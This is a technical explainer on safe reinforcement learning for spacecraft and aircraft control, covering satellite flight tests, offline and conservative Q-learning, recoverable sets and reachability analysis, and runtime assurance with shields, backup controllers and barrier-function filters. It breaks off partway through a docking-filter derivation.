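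A program called the Safety Cage ran alongside the controller. It compared the satellite's telemetry with a list of limits that operators could change from the ground. If any value exceeded its limit, the Safety Cage would switch off the controller and leave the satellite idle, with no commands to the wheels or coils. The wheels would shut down after a set period, and the satellite would wait for an operator to reset it.

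The wheel limits also restrict how fast the satellite can turn. The operators later raised them to 1,500 rpm for two wheels and 700 rpm for the third. If the satellite starts at rest, a wheel at 1,500 rpm can turn it at about 12 degrees per second. The third wheel turns it about its long axis, which takes much less effort, so 700 rpm could turn it at about 24 degrees per second. The separate limit on rotation was still necessary for this reason.

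Switching everything off is safe for InnoCube because it has solar panels on all four long sides and generates enough power even while tumbling. The Safety Cage never had to intervene during the experiments, so its response to a real emergency remains untested.

Since the network had learned without a limit on rotation speed, it could exceed 20 degrees per second on a large turn and trigger a shutdown. The team trained it further in a simulator that included the new limits, and penalised fast rotation. Starting from the existing network preserved what it had learned about turning the satellite.

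On 17 December 2025 the retrained network made seven manoeuvres in a row, six of them the same 120-degree turn. All seven times, it came within 1 degree of its target on each axis and stayed there. The satellite's existing controller came within 1 degree on three of its seven attempts, but later drifted out again on two of those. In another series of six different manoeuvres, the network succeeded on all six and the existing controller on two.

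These results do not show that a learned controller beats a well-tuned conventional one. The existing controller's designers had tuned it by hand without aiming for high performance, because InnoCube's original mission only required pointing to within 17 degrees for laser tracking and 90 degrees for navigation signals. During the tests, the satellite estimated its orientation by adding up gyroscope readings, and no independent measurement confirmed the estimate. The error of less than 1 degree is therefore relative to the satellite's own estimate.

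The six repeated 120-degree turns show the size of the simulation-to-reality gap. The network took 36 to 38 seconds to settle in simulation. In orbit it took 44 to 96 seconds, and the average of 69 seconds was nearly twice as long as in simulation. During an earlier manoeuvre, which took 132 seconds, one wheel twice did not respond to commands for several seconds while turning slowly, then suddenly jumped in speed.

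The team deliberately left these faults out of the simulator to test whether the network would work without such corrections. It did, probably in large part because of feedback. When a wheel failed to respond, the satellite was still off target a second later, so the network issued another command. The task also left time to recover, whereas a lander whose engine does not respond to commands for 20 seconds may already have hit the ground.

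### Learning from recorded data

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed set of past experience, with no new trials. The data include the vehicle's state, the command it received, the state that followed and the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists expert demonstrations, logs from an existing controller and old telemetry among possible sources.

Behavioural cloning can use the same recordings, but offline reinforcement learning also uses the scores, so it can do more than copy. If one flight has a good approach and a poor touchdown, and another has the reverse, offline reinforcement learning may be able to combine the good parts. *Soft Sensors and Process Control using AI and Dynamic Simulation* (2022) describes this as reconnecting fragments of recorded operations, and adds that the method cannot learn operations missing from the data. According to *When Should We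 Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022), offline reinforcement learning has the greatest advantage over cloning when rewards are rare or the data are noisy.

Flight records can also support ordinary training in a simulator. *Perfecting Aircraft Maneuvers with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a pilot's recorded roll, flight path, yaw and speed as targets for a simulated jet trainer. The learner was rewarded for staying close to these targets, and a run could end early if the aircraft strayed too far. This approach still depends on the simulator's accuracy, whereas offline reinforcement learning can work without one.

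#### Why untried commands look too good

Many of these methods estimate a value $Q(s,a)$, which is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. A standard method called Q-learning moves each estimate towards

$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

where $r$ is the recorded reward and $s'$ is the next state. To calculate the maximum, the learner compares every action available in $s'$, including actions that nobody ever took there.

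Suppose ten commands are each actually worth 50 points, but the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 10. Taking the maximum selects the highest estimate, which averages about 65. That inflated value then raises the estimate for the previous step, and so on back through the flight.

A learner that can experiment will try the command, receive about 50 points and lower its estimate, but an offline learner never gets this correction. Its policy is trained to choose commands with high estimated values, so it tends to choose those whose values are most exaggerated.

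#### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a term that makes unfamiliar actions less attractive. The learner looks for the values that solve

$$\min_{Q}\ \alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}[Q(s,a)]\right)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\right]$$

where $D$ is the recorded data. The last term is the usual error. The part in brackets lowers the values of actions that the new policy $\pi$ would choose and raises the values of actions in the data. The number $\alpha$ sets how strong this effect is.

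In the simplest case, with a separate value for every state and action, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$Q(s,a)=y-\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a\mid s)}-1\right)$$

where $\pi_\beta$ is the policy that produced the data. Suppose that the new policy would choose a hard turn 50 per cent of the time in some state, but hard turns make up only 5 per cent of the commands recorded there. The ratio is 10, so the estimated value of a hard turn falls by $9\alpha$. An action that the policy chooses as often as it appears in the data keeps its value.

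Kumar and colleagues prove that if $\alpha$ is large enough, the policy's estimated value in each recorded state is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. In their experiments, the method often earned two to five times the return of earlier offline methods. On several realistic sets of human data, it was the only one to beat simple cloning.

The guarantee has limits for aircraft. The main proof assumes that every possible action has some chance of appearing in the data for every recorded state, but pilots and flight controllers never take many of those actions. The guarantee concerns the average return, so it does not limit the chance of a crash. It also covers only recorded states, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the deployed policy may reach others.

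Too much pessimism in offline training can make a policy get worse before it improves when a team fine-tunes it on the vehicle. *Learning to Control Autonomous Fleets from Observation via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that conservative methods tend to learn values below the true ones. During fine-tuning, a mediocre new command that receives its true value can then look better than a good old command whose value is still too low. One remedy is to keep the values learned offline within a realistic range.

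### What the logs of safe flights leave out

An airline may have records of thousands of landings but almost no data on how to recover from a bad one. If a near-failure happens once in 10,000 flights, a log of 1,000 flights has about a 10 per cent chance of containing one.

Logs of safe flights also do not show where danger begins. If every pilot stayed above a certain speed, the records would look the same whether flying slightly slower was harmless or caused a stall. A conservative learner will usually, and sensibly, stay with the recorded speeds, but a gust can still slow the aircraft, and the learner then has no examples of how to recover.

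Tests by Ballentine and colleagues show how much the amount of data matters. They used a simulated planetary lander in wind to stand in for the real vehicle, and a simpler simulator with no wind and the wrong mass, drag and thrust. They trained policies by cloning and by offline reinforcement learning, then tested each on 200 landings. The table gives the average final error, a sum of the errors in position, angle and speed that is useful only for comparison.

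| Training data | Cloning | Offline reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 25 "real" landings | 19.4 | 14.4 |
| 25 "real" landings plus 1,000 from the simpler simulator | 50.0 | 50.2 |
| Synthetic landings from a standard generator | 15.3 | 15.0 |
| Synthetic landings from a generator that also used the simpler simulator | 10.2 | 7.6 |
| 1,000 "real" landings | 3.4 | 2.8 |

Neural networks trained on the 25 "real" landings generated the synthetic ones. Simply mixing in data from the wrong simulator made the policies much worse. Ballentine and colleagues got better results with a network that learned separately what the two kinds of landing had in common and how they differed, but its error was still more than twice that of a policy trained on 1,000 "real" landings.

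Offline reinforcement learning trained on 1,000 landings also did better than those landings, which had an average error of 4.6. But the team chose the best version of each policy by testing versions on the simulated lander during training. A team with one real lander could not do this, so the results are probably optimistic.

Other aerospace evidence is also limited. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fluid Controls* (2026) trained policies to control simulated airflow around a wing section, using 2,000 recorded runs from a medium policy and 2,000 from an expert one. The new policies only matched the ones that produced the data, although the same method clearly beat them on another test problem. *Resilient UAV Trajectory Planning via Few-Shot Meta-Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses conservative Q-learning to plan drone flights because an ordinary method generally fails on fixed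 data. Lu and colleagues conclude that the benefits for spacecraft are not yet well established and stress the need for data on safety-critical states.

### Failures that nobody modelled

A simulator cannot produce a kind of failure that its designers left out. The simulator for the X-62A's fighter agents, for example, had no rules about overloading the airframe. More simulated flights would not have revealed the problem, because the simulated aircraft could not break. Recorded data similarly contain no examples of failures that have not happened yet.

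Tests with real components can reveal some of what a simulation leaves out. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Satellite Attitude Control* (2025) describes policies trained in simulation that then worked on a test bench with representative flight hardware. The paper warns that nothing guarantees their stability in every situation, and recommends moving to flight tests in small steps.

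Runtime checks help because they can respond to a symptom without identifying its cause. InnoCube's Safety Cage would switch off the controller when the satellite's rotation reached 20 degrees per second, whether the spin came from a software bug, a faulty wheel or a bad command. This answers the objection well for failures that develop slowly and show up in something the satellite measures. It answers it less well when the measurement is wrong. If a gyroscope's reading were too low, the controller and the Safety Cage would both be using it.

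A check also needs a safe response to trigger. InnoCube can switch off its wheels and wait for help, but a lander 50 metres above the ground cannot. The lander's check would have to trigger while a safe landing was still possible, so engineers need to work out in advance which states the lander can recover from.

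## Working out which states a vehicle can recover from

Suppose a spacecraft in full working order is 20 metres from a space station and closing at 3 metres per second. Its thrusters can slow it by at most 0.1 metres per second every second, and it has no room to steer around the station, so no controller can prevent a collision. Even with full braking, it will hit the station in 7.6 seconds at 2.2 metres per second. A safety check that predicted only one second ahead would not detect the collision for more than six of those seconds.

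### The docking boundary

A vehicle that brakes at a constant rate $a$ from speed $v$ travels $v^2/2a$ before it stops. It stops in time only if this is no more than the distance $d$ that remains, so the highest closing speed from which it can recover is

$$v_{\max}=\sqrt{2ad}=\sqrt{2\times 0.1\times 20}=2\ \text{m/s}.$$

On a graph of closing speed against distance from the station, the boundary is a curve that starts at zero and flattens as the distance grows. Stopping from twice the speed takes four times the distance, so the limit is 1 metre per second at 5 metres, 2 at 20 metres and 4 at 80 metres. A vehicle below the curve can still stop in time, but one above it will hit the station.

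Real docking ends in gentle contact. *Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional Systems* (Thorup, Castelletto and colleagues, 2026) uses tolerances from the international docking standard that allow contact at 0.03 to 0.10 metres per second. Allowing for this contact speed raises the speed limit at 20 metres only from 2 to 2.002 metres per second, so the simpler formula is accurate enough here.

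### Recoverable sets and forward invariance

The failure set, $F$, contains every state that counts as a catastrophe, such as hitting the station. The recoverable set contains the states from which some available sequence of actions keeps the vehicle out of $F$ for ever:

$$\mathcal{R}=\{x_0:\ \text{some sequence of actions keeps } x(t)\notin F\ \text{for all } t\ge 0\}.$$

Researchers also call the set of recoverable states the viability kernel. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) notes that a vehicle outside this set will, by definition, reach the failure set in finite time.

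A set is forward invariant under a given controller if a vehicle that starts inside it never leaves. For the docking spacecraft, let $h=2ad-v^2$, which is zero on the boundary and positive below it. Under full braking, the distance falls at rate $v$ and the speed falls at rate $a$, so

$$\frac{dh}{dt}=2a(-v)-2v(-a)=0.$$

A spacecraft on the boundary that brakes fully moves along the curve and comes to rest just as it reaches the station. If it brakes any less, $h$ becomes negative and the spacecraft can no longer avoid hitting the station. Well below the boundary, any action is safe for the moment, even accelerating, so a runtime check can wait until the vehicle nears the boundary before overriding a learned policy.

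*A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) notes that the recoverable set contains every set in which some controller could keep the vehicle safe, which makes it the least restrictive safe set.

### Why a short look ahead fails

*A novel approach with safety metrics for real-time exploration of uncertain environments* (Mannucci, van Kampen and colleagues, 2016) calls a state "lead-to-fatal" if the vehicle is still intact but can no longer avoid failure. The researchers, at Delft University of Technology, tested how well a controller could avoid such states by predicting only a few steps ahead.

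The controller had only bounds on the vehicle's behaviour. For a simulated quadrotor, for example, the turning rate was given as between 45 and 60 degrees per second. The team divided the quadrotor's possible states into 480,000 cells and linked each cell to every cell that an action might lead to from any state inside it. At every step, the controller predicted where each command might leave the vehicle three to five steps later, and chose the command with the best safety score.

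The team compared two ways of scoring. The "operative metric" gave 1 point to cells the vehicle had visited, 0 to cells its sensors had found clear, −100 to unknown cells and −1,000,000 to possibly fatal ones. The "proximity metric" favoured cells close to those already visited.

The quadrotor had to fly for 150 seconds in a room 10 metres square, with a sensor that gave a warning within 2.5 metres of a wall. Under random commands, it flew for about 10 seconds on average. It completed every run with the operative metric and 44 per cent of runs with the proximity metric.

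The second task was to control an aircraft's elevator, the tail surface that pitches the nose up or down. The aircraft had to stay within 80 feet of its starting altitude for 60 seconds without stalling. Only 15.7 per cent of runs succeeded with the operative metric, and 22 per cent with the proximity metric.

The elevator affects altitude slowly because it first changes how fast the nose is pitching, which changes the wing's angle to the air, then the flight path, and finally the altitude. The controller predicted at most half a second ahead, so it let the aircraft sink as long as the predicted altitude stayed within limits. Eventually it rated every command it could consider as unsafe, began picking commands at random, and soon failed. Predicting further ahead would not have been a simple fix, because the range of possible outcomes widens with each step until the prediction is of little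 use.

*Safe Exploration Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (Mannucci, Van Kampen and colleagues, 2018), a later paper from the Delft team, describes SHERPA, an algorithm that avoided dangerous states in a simplified quadrotor task. For aircraft altitude control, the team again needed safety metrics, which it used in a second algorithm called OptiSHERPA.

### Working backwards from failure

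Engineers can avoid the limits of a short prediction by starting from the failures and working backwards:

1. Divide the possible states into cells, and mark those in the failure set as lost.
2. Mark any other cell as lost if every available action there leads to a lost cell.
3. Repeat step 2 until it finds no more cells to mark.

The unmarked cells form the recoverable set. Suppose a vehicle's speed is measured in metres per step, and at each step it can slow by 1 before moving forward. If the vehicle has speed 2 and is 0 metres from a wall, braking still carries it 1 metre into the wall, so the first pass marks that state as lost. At speed 3 and 2 metres away, braking avoids the wall on that step but leads to the state just marked, so the second pass marks this one too. At speed 3 and 3 metres away, the vehicle can stop exactly at the wall, so no pass marks that state.

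### A game against the worst disturbance

This procedure assumes that each action has one known result, but wind or another spacecraft may also push the vehicle. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability treats such disturbances as an opponent in a game. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) explains that the opponent may react instantly to each command but cannot foresee later ones. The method assumes the worst possible push at every moment because a vehicle that can survive that can survive any other.

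Let $l(x)$ be the vehicle's distance from the failure set, which is negative inside it. The value $V(x,t)$ is the smallest distance that will occur between time $t$ and the end of the calculation, $T$, if the controller chooses the best commands $u$ and the opponent the worst disturbances $w$. It satisfies

$$\min\left\{\frac{\partial V}{\partial t}+\max_{u}\min_{w}\,\nabla V\cdot f(x,u,w),\ \ l(x)-V\right\}=0,\qquad V(x,T)=l(x)$$

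where $f$ is the model of how the vehicle moves. A computer starts at time $T$, where the value is simply the present distance, and steps backwards. The first term works out how the value changes over a moment of play. The second stops the value from exceeding the present distance, so that a vehicle which passes through the failure set does not count as safe once it is out again. If $V$ is zero or less, the opponent can force a failure. The solution also supplies the best command for each state.

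Hui, Kam and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Spacecraft Collision Avoidance*, applied this to two satellites in the same orbit. The controlled satellite could accelerate at up to 0.1 metres per second squared in each direction, and the other's unpredictable motion could add up to 0.05. With these figures in the docking example, the spacecraft can count on only 0.05 of net braking, and its closest approach in the worst case is

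$$V=d-\frac{v^2}{2(0.1-0.05)}.$$

A vehicle 20 metres away and closing at 1 metre per second can always stop with at least 10 metres to spare. At that distance, this margin falls to zero at a closing speed of 1.41 metres per second, which is the new limit. If the disturbance could be as strong as the brakes, no closing speed would be safe.

The calculation also has to cover enough time. Without any disturbance, a spacecraft at 20 metres and 2 metres per second needs 20 seconds to stop. A calculation covering only 10 seconds would wrongly put the speed limit at 2.5 metres per second, because a spacecraft moving at between 2 and 2.5 metres per second would crash after those 10 seconds ended.

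Bansal and colleagues describe a real quadrotor that used this method while it learned in flight through reinforcement learning. It did not crash, even though the safety analysis treated it as a point mass, and it backed away safely from a strong disturbance.

### Why the grid runs out

The docking example has two state variables, distance and speed. With 51 grid points for each, a computer must find 51 × 51 = 2,601 values. Braking also uses propellant, and adding the amount left as a third variable would raise the total to about 133,000, with each further variable multiplying it by 51 again.

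| State variables | Example | Grid points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Distance and closing speed | 2,601 |
| 4 | Two satellites moving in one plane | 6.8 million |
| 6 | Docking in one plane, with rotation | 17.6 billion |
| 13 | Docking in three dimensions, with rotation | about 10²² |

At four bytes per value, the six-variable grid would take up about 70 gigabytes and the last grid more than 60 billion terabytes. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) puts the practical limit at about five variables.

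Some problems can be split into smaller ones. In Thorup and colleagues' model of docking in one plane, rotation does not affect how the spacecraft travels, so they solved a four-variable problem and a two-variable problem separately. With 51 points per variable, splitting the problem would reduce the total from 17.6 billion points to 6.8 million. In their three-dimensional model, the thrusters turn with the spacecraft, so the direction of each push depends on the spacecraft's orientation and the problem cannot be split in the same way.

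### Lyapunov functions and neural networks

Engineers who cannot compute the whole recoverable set may still find a smaller safe set inside it by using a Lyapunov function. This function assigns each state a number, similar to energy, that is zero at a target state, positive elsewhere, and never rises under a chosen controller. A vehicle that starts below a given level therefore stays below it, so the states below that level form a forward-invariant set. If that set contains no failures, a vehicle inside it is safe under that controller.

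Suppose a controller holds the docking spacecraft 10 metres from the station, like a damped spring. Let $s$ be its displacement from that point and $\dot{s}$ its velocity. The controller commands an acceleration of $-ks-c\dot{s}$, and a suitable function is

$$W=\tfrac{1}{2}\dot{s}^2+\tfrac{1}{2}ks^2,\qquad \frac{dW}{dt}=-c\,\dot{s}^2\le 0.$$

With $k=0.007$ and $c=0.084$, the command stays within the 0.1 limit throughout the largest such set that does not extend past the station. This set allows a closing speed of 0.84 metres per second at the 10-metre point, whereas the true limit there is 1.41. The method doesn't require computing a grid, but it excludes many states from which the spacecraft could stop. Computers can search for functions that exclude fewer of them.

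The DeepReach method trains a neural network to approximate the value $V$ by satisfying the Hamilton–Jacobi equation at randomly chosen states, so it needs no grid. Thorup and colleagues added examples from a trajectory planner and trained a network for the 13-variable docking problem in about 28 hours. Their version identifies the states from which the spacecraft can dock, as well as those from which it can avoid a collision.

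The spacecraft docked in 98.88 per cent of 10,000 simulated attempts, collided in 0.58 per cent and ran out of time in the rest. The starting states were random, so some of the 58 collisions may have been unavoidable from the start. The simulation had no disturbances and the target did not tumble, so a real docking would be harder.

*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng and Sahin, 2026) reports accurate results on test problems with up to 80 dimensions. It also describes using a learned safety filter to avoid collisions in an experiment with a physical model racing car.

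A network's answer is only an estimate, and it is hardest to check on problems with many variables, where engineers need it most. *ConDR* (2026) compares its networks with a grid solution of about 531,000 points on a three-variable problem, but no such solution exists for its 9- and 13-variable problems. Researchers can instead test many random states and derive a statistical bound on how often the network is wrong, but this does not show that the network is right in the particular state a vehicle will reach.

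### Hypersonic flight

In February 2026, Rastgoftar combined a recoverable set with reinforcement learning for a simulated hypersonic vehicle. The vehicle's four state variables are altitude, speed, the angle at which it climbs or descends, and mass, which falls as it burns fuel. The learner chooses from 20 commands, each pairing one of five angles of attack (3 to 15 degrees) with one of four throttle settings (25 to 100 per cent). Its task is to keep the vehicle cruising level at an altitude of 35 kilometres and a speed of 2,500 metres per second, about Mach 8.

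The study defines a "safety box" that extends 8 kilometres, 800 metres per second and 5 degrees either side of the cruise condition. Leaving the box lowers the reward but does not count as a failure. The run ends if the vehicle breaks a hard limit on the air pressure on the vehicle, the load on its structure, heating or Mach number, which must stay between 4 and 15.

Rastgoftar built the set by the backward method. The possible states are divided into roughly 10,000 cells, each with one representative state. A computer simulates each of the 20 commands for one step from every representative state. It keeps a command only if the next state is within every hard limit and lies in a cell that has not been removed. It then removes cells with no commands left and repeats the process until nothing changes. It also removes cells from which the vehicle cannot reach a chosen goal region. The learner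 can use only the remaining commands, even when it explores, so the set acts as a shield.

Rastgoftar reports one run, in which the vehicle started at too steep an angle for the safety box, levelled out, entered the box and stayed there without breaking a hard limit. Rastgoftar does not compare the method with an unshielded learner or report how many violations occurred during training, so the study shows that the method can work but not how many failures it prevents.

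The guarantee also applies only to one representative state per cell, rather than to every state the vehicle could be in. Dividing four variables into 10,000 cells gives about ten intervals for each variable. Even if the ten altitude intervals covered only the safety box, each would be 1.6 kilometres deep, and air density changes by about a quarter over that height. The representative state could therefore be within the pressure limit while a vehicle lower in the same cell exceeds it. The training procedure includes a rule for restarting after a hard limit is broken, which would be unnecessary if the recoverable set were exact. Considering every state in a cell, as the Delft team does, is safer but leaves fewer commands to choose from. The model also leaves out wind and other disturbances.

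### When the assumptions are wrong

Suppose the docking spacecraft loses 20 per cent of its braking, for example because one of five thrusters fails. The speed limit at 20 metres falls from 2 to $\sqrt{2\times 0.08\times 20}=1.79$ metres per second, and the whole curve drops by about 11 per cent. A spacecraft travelling at the old limit 20 metres from the station now needs 25 metres to stop, so it hits the station at 0.89 metres per second, almost nine times the fastest contact that the docking tolerances allow.

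Other errors lower the limit too, and they can occur together.

| Situation when the instruments show 20 metres | Highest recoverable speed (m/s) |
|---|---|
| Everything as assumed | 2.00 |
| True distance is 18 metres | 1.90 |
| Braking is 20% weaker | 1.79 |
| Disturbance of up to 0.05 m/s² | 1.41 |
| All three | 1.04 |

Engineers can compute separate sets of recoverable states for faults they foresee. *Characterization and Analysis of Emergency Landing Flight Envelopes with Graded Safety Specifications* (2026) lists earlier work that did this for aircraft with a failed engine, structural damage, reduced thrust or faulty controls. It also notes that damage can change an aircraft's aerodynamics and centre of gravity in ways that are hard to predict. A set for the right fault helps only if the vehicle detects the fault while it can still recover.

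Errors in the vehicle's estimate of its own position can be just as serious. In *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, Paudel and Borquez (2026) simulated a quadrotor flying towards an obstacle of radius 0.5 metres in the worst possible wind. The quadrotor's position estimate was typically wrong by up to about 15 centimetres in each direction. With a safety filter based on the ordinary recoverable set, which treated the estimate as exact, the quadrotor hit the obstacle in 70.8 per cent of 2,000 runs. On average, the filter did not act until the quadrotor was 0.78 metres from the obstacle's centre.

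Paudel and Borquez then made the uncertainty of the estimate part of the state and treated unexpected sensor readings as further moves by the opponent. The new filter acted at 1.41 metres and had no collisions in 2,000 runs, but the region it treated as unsafe was on average 3.65 times as large. The filter guarantees that the quadrotor has at least a 98.9 per cent chance of being clear of the obstacle at any given moment, provided the uncertainty estimate is correct. They do not prove a limit on the risk over a whole flight, which is what matters to the owner of a single vehicle.

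### Cautious sets and useful sets

An easy way to allow for errors is to assume weaker brakes, stronger disturbances and worse sensors. Hui and colleagues acknowledge that planning for every permitted disturbance, however unlikely, can rule out states that are safe in practice. In another of Paudel and Borquez's tests, which used deliberately noisy sensors, one vehicle had to avoid a pursuer. Their filter cut collisions from 25–31 per cent of runs to 0.1–2.5 per cent, but it intervened in at least 91 per cent of runs. So in about two-thirds of all runs, it intervened when there would have been no collision without it.

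Simple rules also reduce performance. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) derives how much thrust a spacecraft needs to obey a speed limit that decreases linearly as it nears its target. In a typical low orbit, a limit of 0.1 metres per second plus 0.065 for every metre from the target would require an acceleration of about 0.094 metres per second squared, which the spacecraft in the docking example can produce. The rule is easy to check, but at 20 metres it allows only 1.4 metres per second instead of 2.

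Thorup and colleagues measured both kinds of error on the six-variable docking problem, using a grid solution as the reference. A state is "safe" here if the spacecraft can dock from it within 10 seconds without a collision.

| Method | Safe states correctly included | Other states wrongly included |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DeepReach | 10.8% | 0.01% |
| Reinforcement learning | 95.6% | 58.5% |
| Thorup and colleagues | 81.1% | 0.15% |

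The reinforcement learning method found more of the safe states than any other method, but it also accepted more than half of the unsafe ones, so a state it accepted could easily be unsafe. Almost all the states that plain DeepReach accepted were safe, but it missed nearly nine-tenths of the safe states.

Crowded surroundings make it harder for a method to be cautious without ruling out states that are safe. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) tested a ten-variable quadrotor model among spherical obstacles. Its method recovered 99.5 per cent of the reference safe set when there were few obstacles and 79 per cent when there were many. Across all its tests, between 0.004 and 0.16 per cent of runs ended in a collision.

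Too much caution also gives a learner less experience. In the Delft experiments, a quadrotor using the proximity metric happened to begin with a steady turn and kept turning for the rest of the run. It never hit a wall, but it stopped exploring the room.

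## Checking and replacing unsafe commands during flight

A recoverable set protects a vehicle only if something on board blocks commands that would take the vehicle out of the set. Runtime assurance does this with a monitor that checks each command from the learned policy and changes or replaces the unsafe ones. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain that the monitor uses only the vehicle's state and the proposed command, so it works the same whether a person, a formula or a neural network produced the command. A team can therefore retrain the network without verifying the monitor again.

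A small monitor is also easier to verify than a large network. In commercial aviation, designers must guard against any dangerous failure expected more than about once in a billion flight hours. That is about 114,000 years, so no flight test can show that a network is this reliable. Engineers have a better chance of proving that a short piece of checking code works correctly.

### Shields that remove actions

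A shield is a runtime check, computed from a model and a formal safety rule, that removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses one or before the vehicle carries it out. Engineers build and use one as follows:

1. Describe the vehicle as a finite set of states and actions, including anything its surroundings might do.
2. Write the safety rule in a form a computer can check, such as "never go past the wall".
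3. Work backwards from the failures to find the states from which the vehicle can always obey the rule.
4. For each of those states, list the actions that can lead only to other states on the list.
5. In flight, look up the current state and remove every action that is not on its list.

Suppose a vehicle is 3 metres from a wall and moving at 2 metres per step. Before each move, it can slow down by 1, keep its speed or speed up by 1. If it speeds up, it will reach the wall at a speed of 3, too fast to stop, so the shield removes that action. If it keeps its speed, it will be 1 metre from the wall and can still stop exactly at the wall by braking at every step from then on. The shield therefore allows this action, but at the next step it will allow only braking.

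Suppose the policy gives probabilities of 60 per cent to speeding up, 30 per cent to keeping its speed and 10 per cent to slowing down. If the shield blocks speeding up as unsafe, the other two probabilities are rescaled to 75 and 25 per cent. The learner can still explore, but only among actions that are safe in the model.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review in *Communications of the ACM*, describes shielding as a way to make reinforcement learning provably safe. The proof is about a model of the vehicle, so it holds for the real vehicle only if the model includes every transition the vehicle can make. Rastgoftar used this kind of shield on a simulated hypersonic vehicle, and the shield's main weakness was the coarse grid it relied on.

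Shields can also enforce rules about the order of events, such as never firing a thruster while the docking latches are closed. They suit vehicles with a short list of possible actions. A thruster that can produce any force up to a maximum has infinitely many possible actions, so engineers must either divide its range into a few levels or use one of the two designs below.

### Switching to a backup controller

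The Simplex architecture, which engineers at Carnegie Mellon University described in the 1990s, pairs a high-performance controller with a backup controller. The backup controller is simpler and trusted, and takes over when the monitor rejects the learned policy. At every step, the system does the following:

1. The learned policy proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the command would produce.
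3. If that state is in a set from which the backup controller can keep the vehicle safe, the vehicle carries out the command.
4. Otherwise, the vehicle carries out the backup controller's command.

The vehicle never leaves the set, because every accepted command keeps it inside and so does the backup controller. This holds for any policy, even one that chooses commands at random.

An explicit monitor checks the predicted state against a formula that engineers worked out before the flight. An implicit monitor instead simulates the backup controller from the predicted state for a fixed time. It accepts the command if the simulated vehicle stays within its limits and ends in a state known to be safe, such as a hover, a circular holding pattern or an orbit that avoids the other spacecraft. This takes more computing in flight, and errors in the simulation grow with its length, but engineers need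 to find only a small set of safe states in advance.

The F-16's automatic ground-collision system is an implicit monitor with a human as the main controller. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while an instructor in another aircraft radioed three times for the student to recover. The system predicted a collision with the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

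According to Hobbs and colleagues, the designers of an automatic ground collision avoidance system ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. Pilots can switch the system off, and one said that a single false alarm would probably make them do so. The designers therefore asked pilots to dive at the ground and pull up when they became uncomfortable. From these tests, the designers concluded that pilots would not object to a takeover in the last 1.5 seconds before recovery became impossible.

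A switch for the docking spacecraft can intervene just as rarely. Suppose the spacecraft is 20 metres from the station and closing at 1.5 metres per second. Its speed limit at distance $d$ is $\sqrt{2\times 0.1\times d}$, as before. The check runs once a second, and the policy keeps requesting an acceleration of 0.05 metres per second squared towards the station.

The switch accepts the first three requests because the spacecraft could still stop after each one. The fourth would leave it 13.6 metres away at 1.7 metres per second, where the limit is 1.65, so the backup controller brakes fully instead. After six seconds of braking, the spacecraft is far enough below the limit for the switch to accept another request to speed up, but one second later the backup controller brakes again.

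Engineers call this rapid alternation chatter, and it can wear out thrusters and disturb other equipment. One remedy is to latch the switch, so that the backup controller stays in control until some condition is met. The F-16's system continues its manoeuvre until the path ahead is clear. Other systems, such as InnoCube's Safety Cage, stay latched until a person resets them.

Backup controllers also differ in how much they can do. In their 2026 framework for testing spacecraft, Hobbs and colleagues distinguish a recovery system, which prevents one kind of accident, from a reversionary system, which hands over to a controller that can finish the mission. A satellite that turns its solar panels to the Sun and waits for instructions has recovered but is no longer carrying out its mission.

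### Changing a command as little as possible

A filter adjusts the policy's command instead of replacing it. Most filters of this type use a control barrier function, $h$, which is a function of the state that is non-negative on a safe set and whose permitted rate of decrease keeps the system inside that set. The rule is

$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\alpha h$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number that the designers choose. Far inside the set, $h$ is large and may fall quickly. As the vehicle nears the boundary, $h$ must fall more and more slowly, and on the boundary it may not fall at all. If $h$ starts at 0.5 and $\alpha$ is 0.1 per second, then after 10 seconds $h$ is still at least 0.18.

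At each step the filter looks for the command $u$ that is closest to the policy's request and obeys the rule:

$$\min_{u}\ \lVert u-u_{\text{policy}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h(x)\cdot f(x,u)+\alpha h(x)\ge 0,\quad u_{\min}\le u\le u_{\max}.$$

Here $f(x,u)$ models how the state $x$ changes, so the first term of the constraint is $dh/dt$. For most vehicles the command enters the equations of motion linearly, which makes the problem a quadratic program, with a squared objective and linear constraints. An onboard computer can solve it quickly and reliably.

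#### The docking filter by hand

For the docking spacecraft, let $h$ be the gap between the speed limit and the actual closing speed $v$:

$$h=\sqrt{2ad}-v.$$

With $a=0.1$, $d=20$ and $v=1.5$, the limit is 2 metres per second and $h$ is 0.5. Let $u$ be the acceleration towards the station. The distance shrinks at rate $v$ and the speed grows at rate $u$, so

$$\frac{dh}{dt}=-\frac{av}{\sqrt{2ad}}-u=-\frac{0.1\times 1.5}{2}-u=-0.075-u.$$

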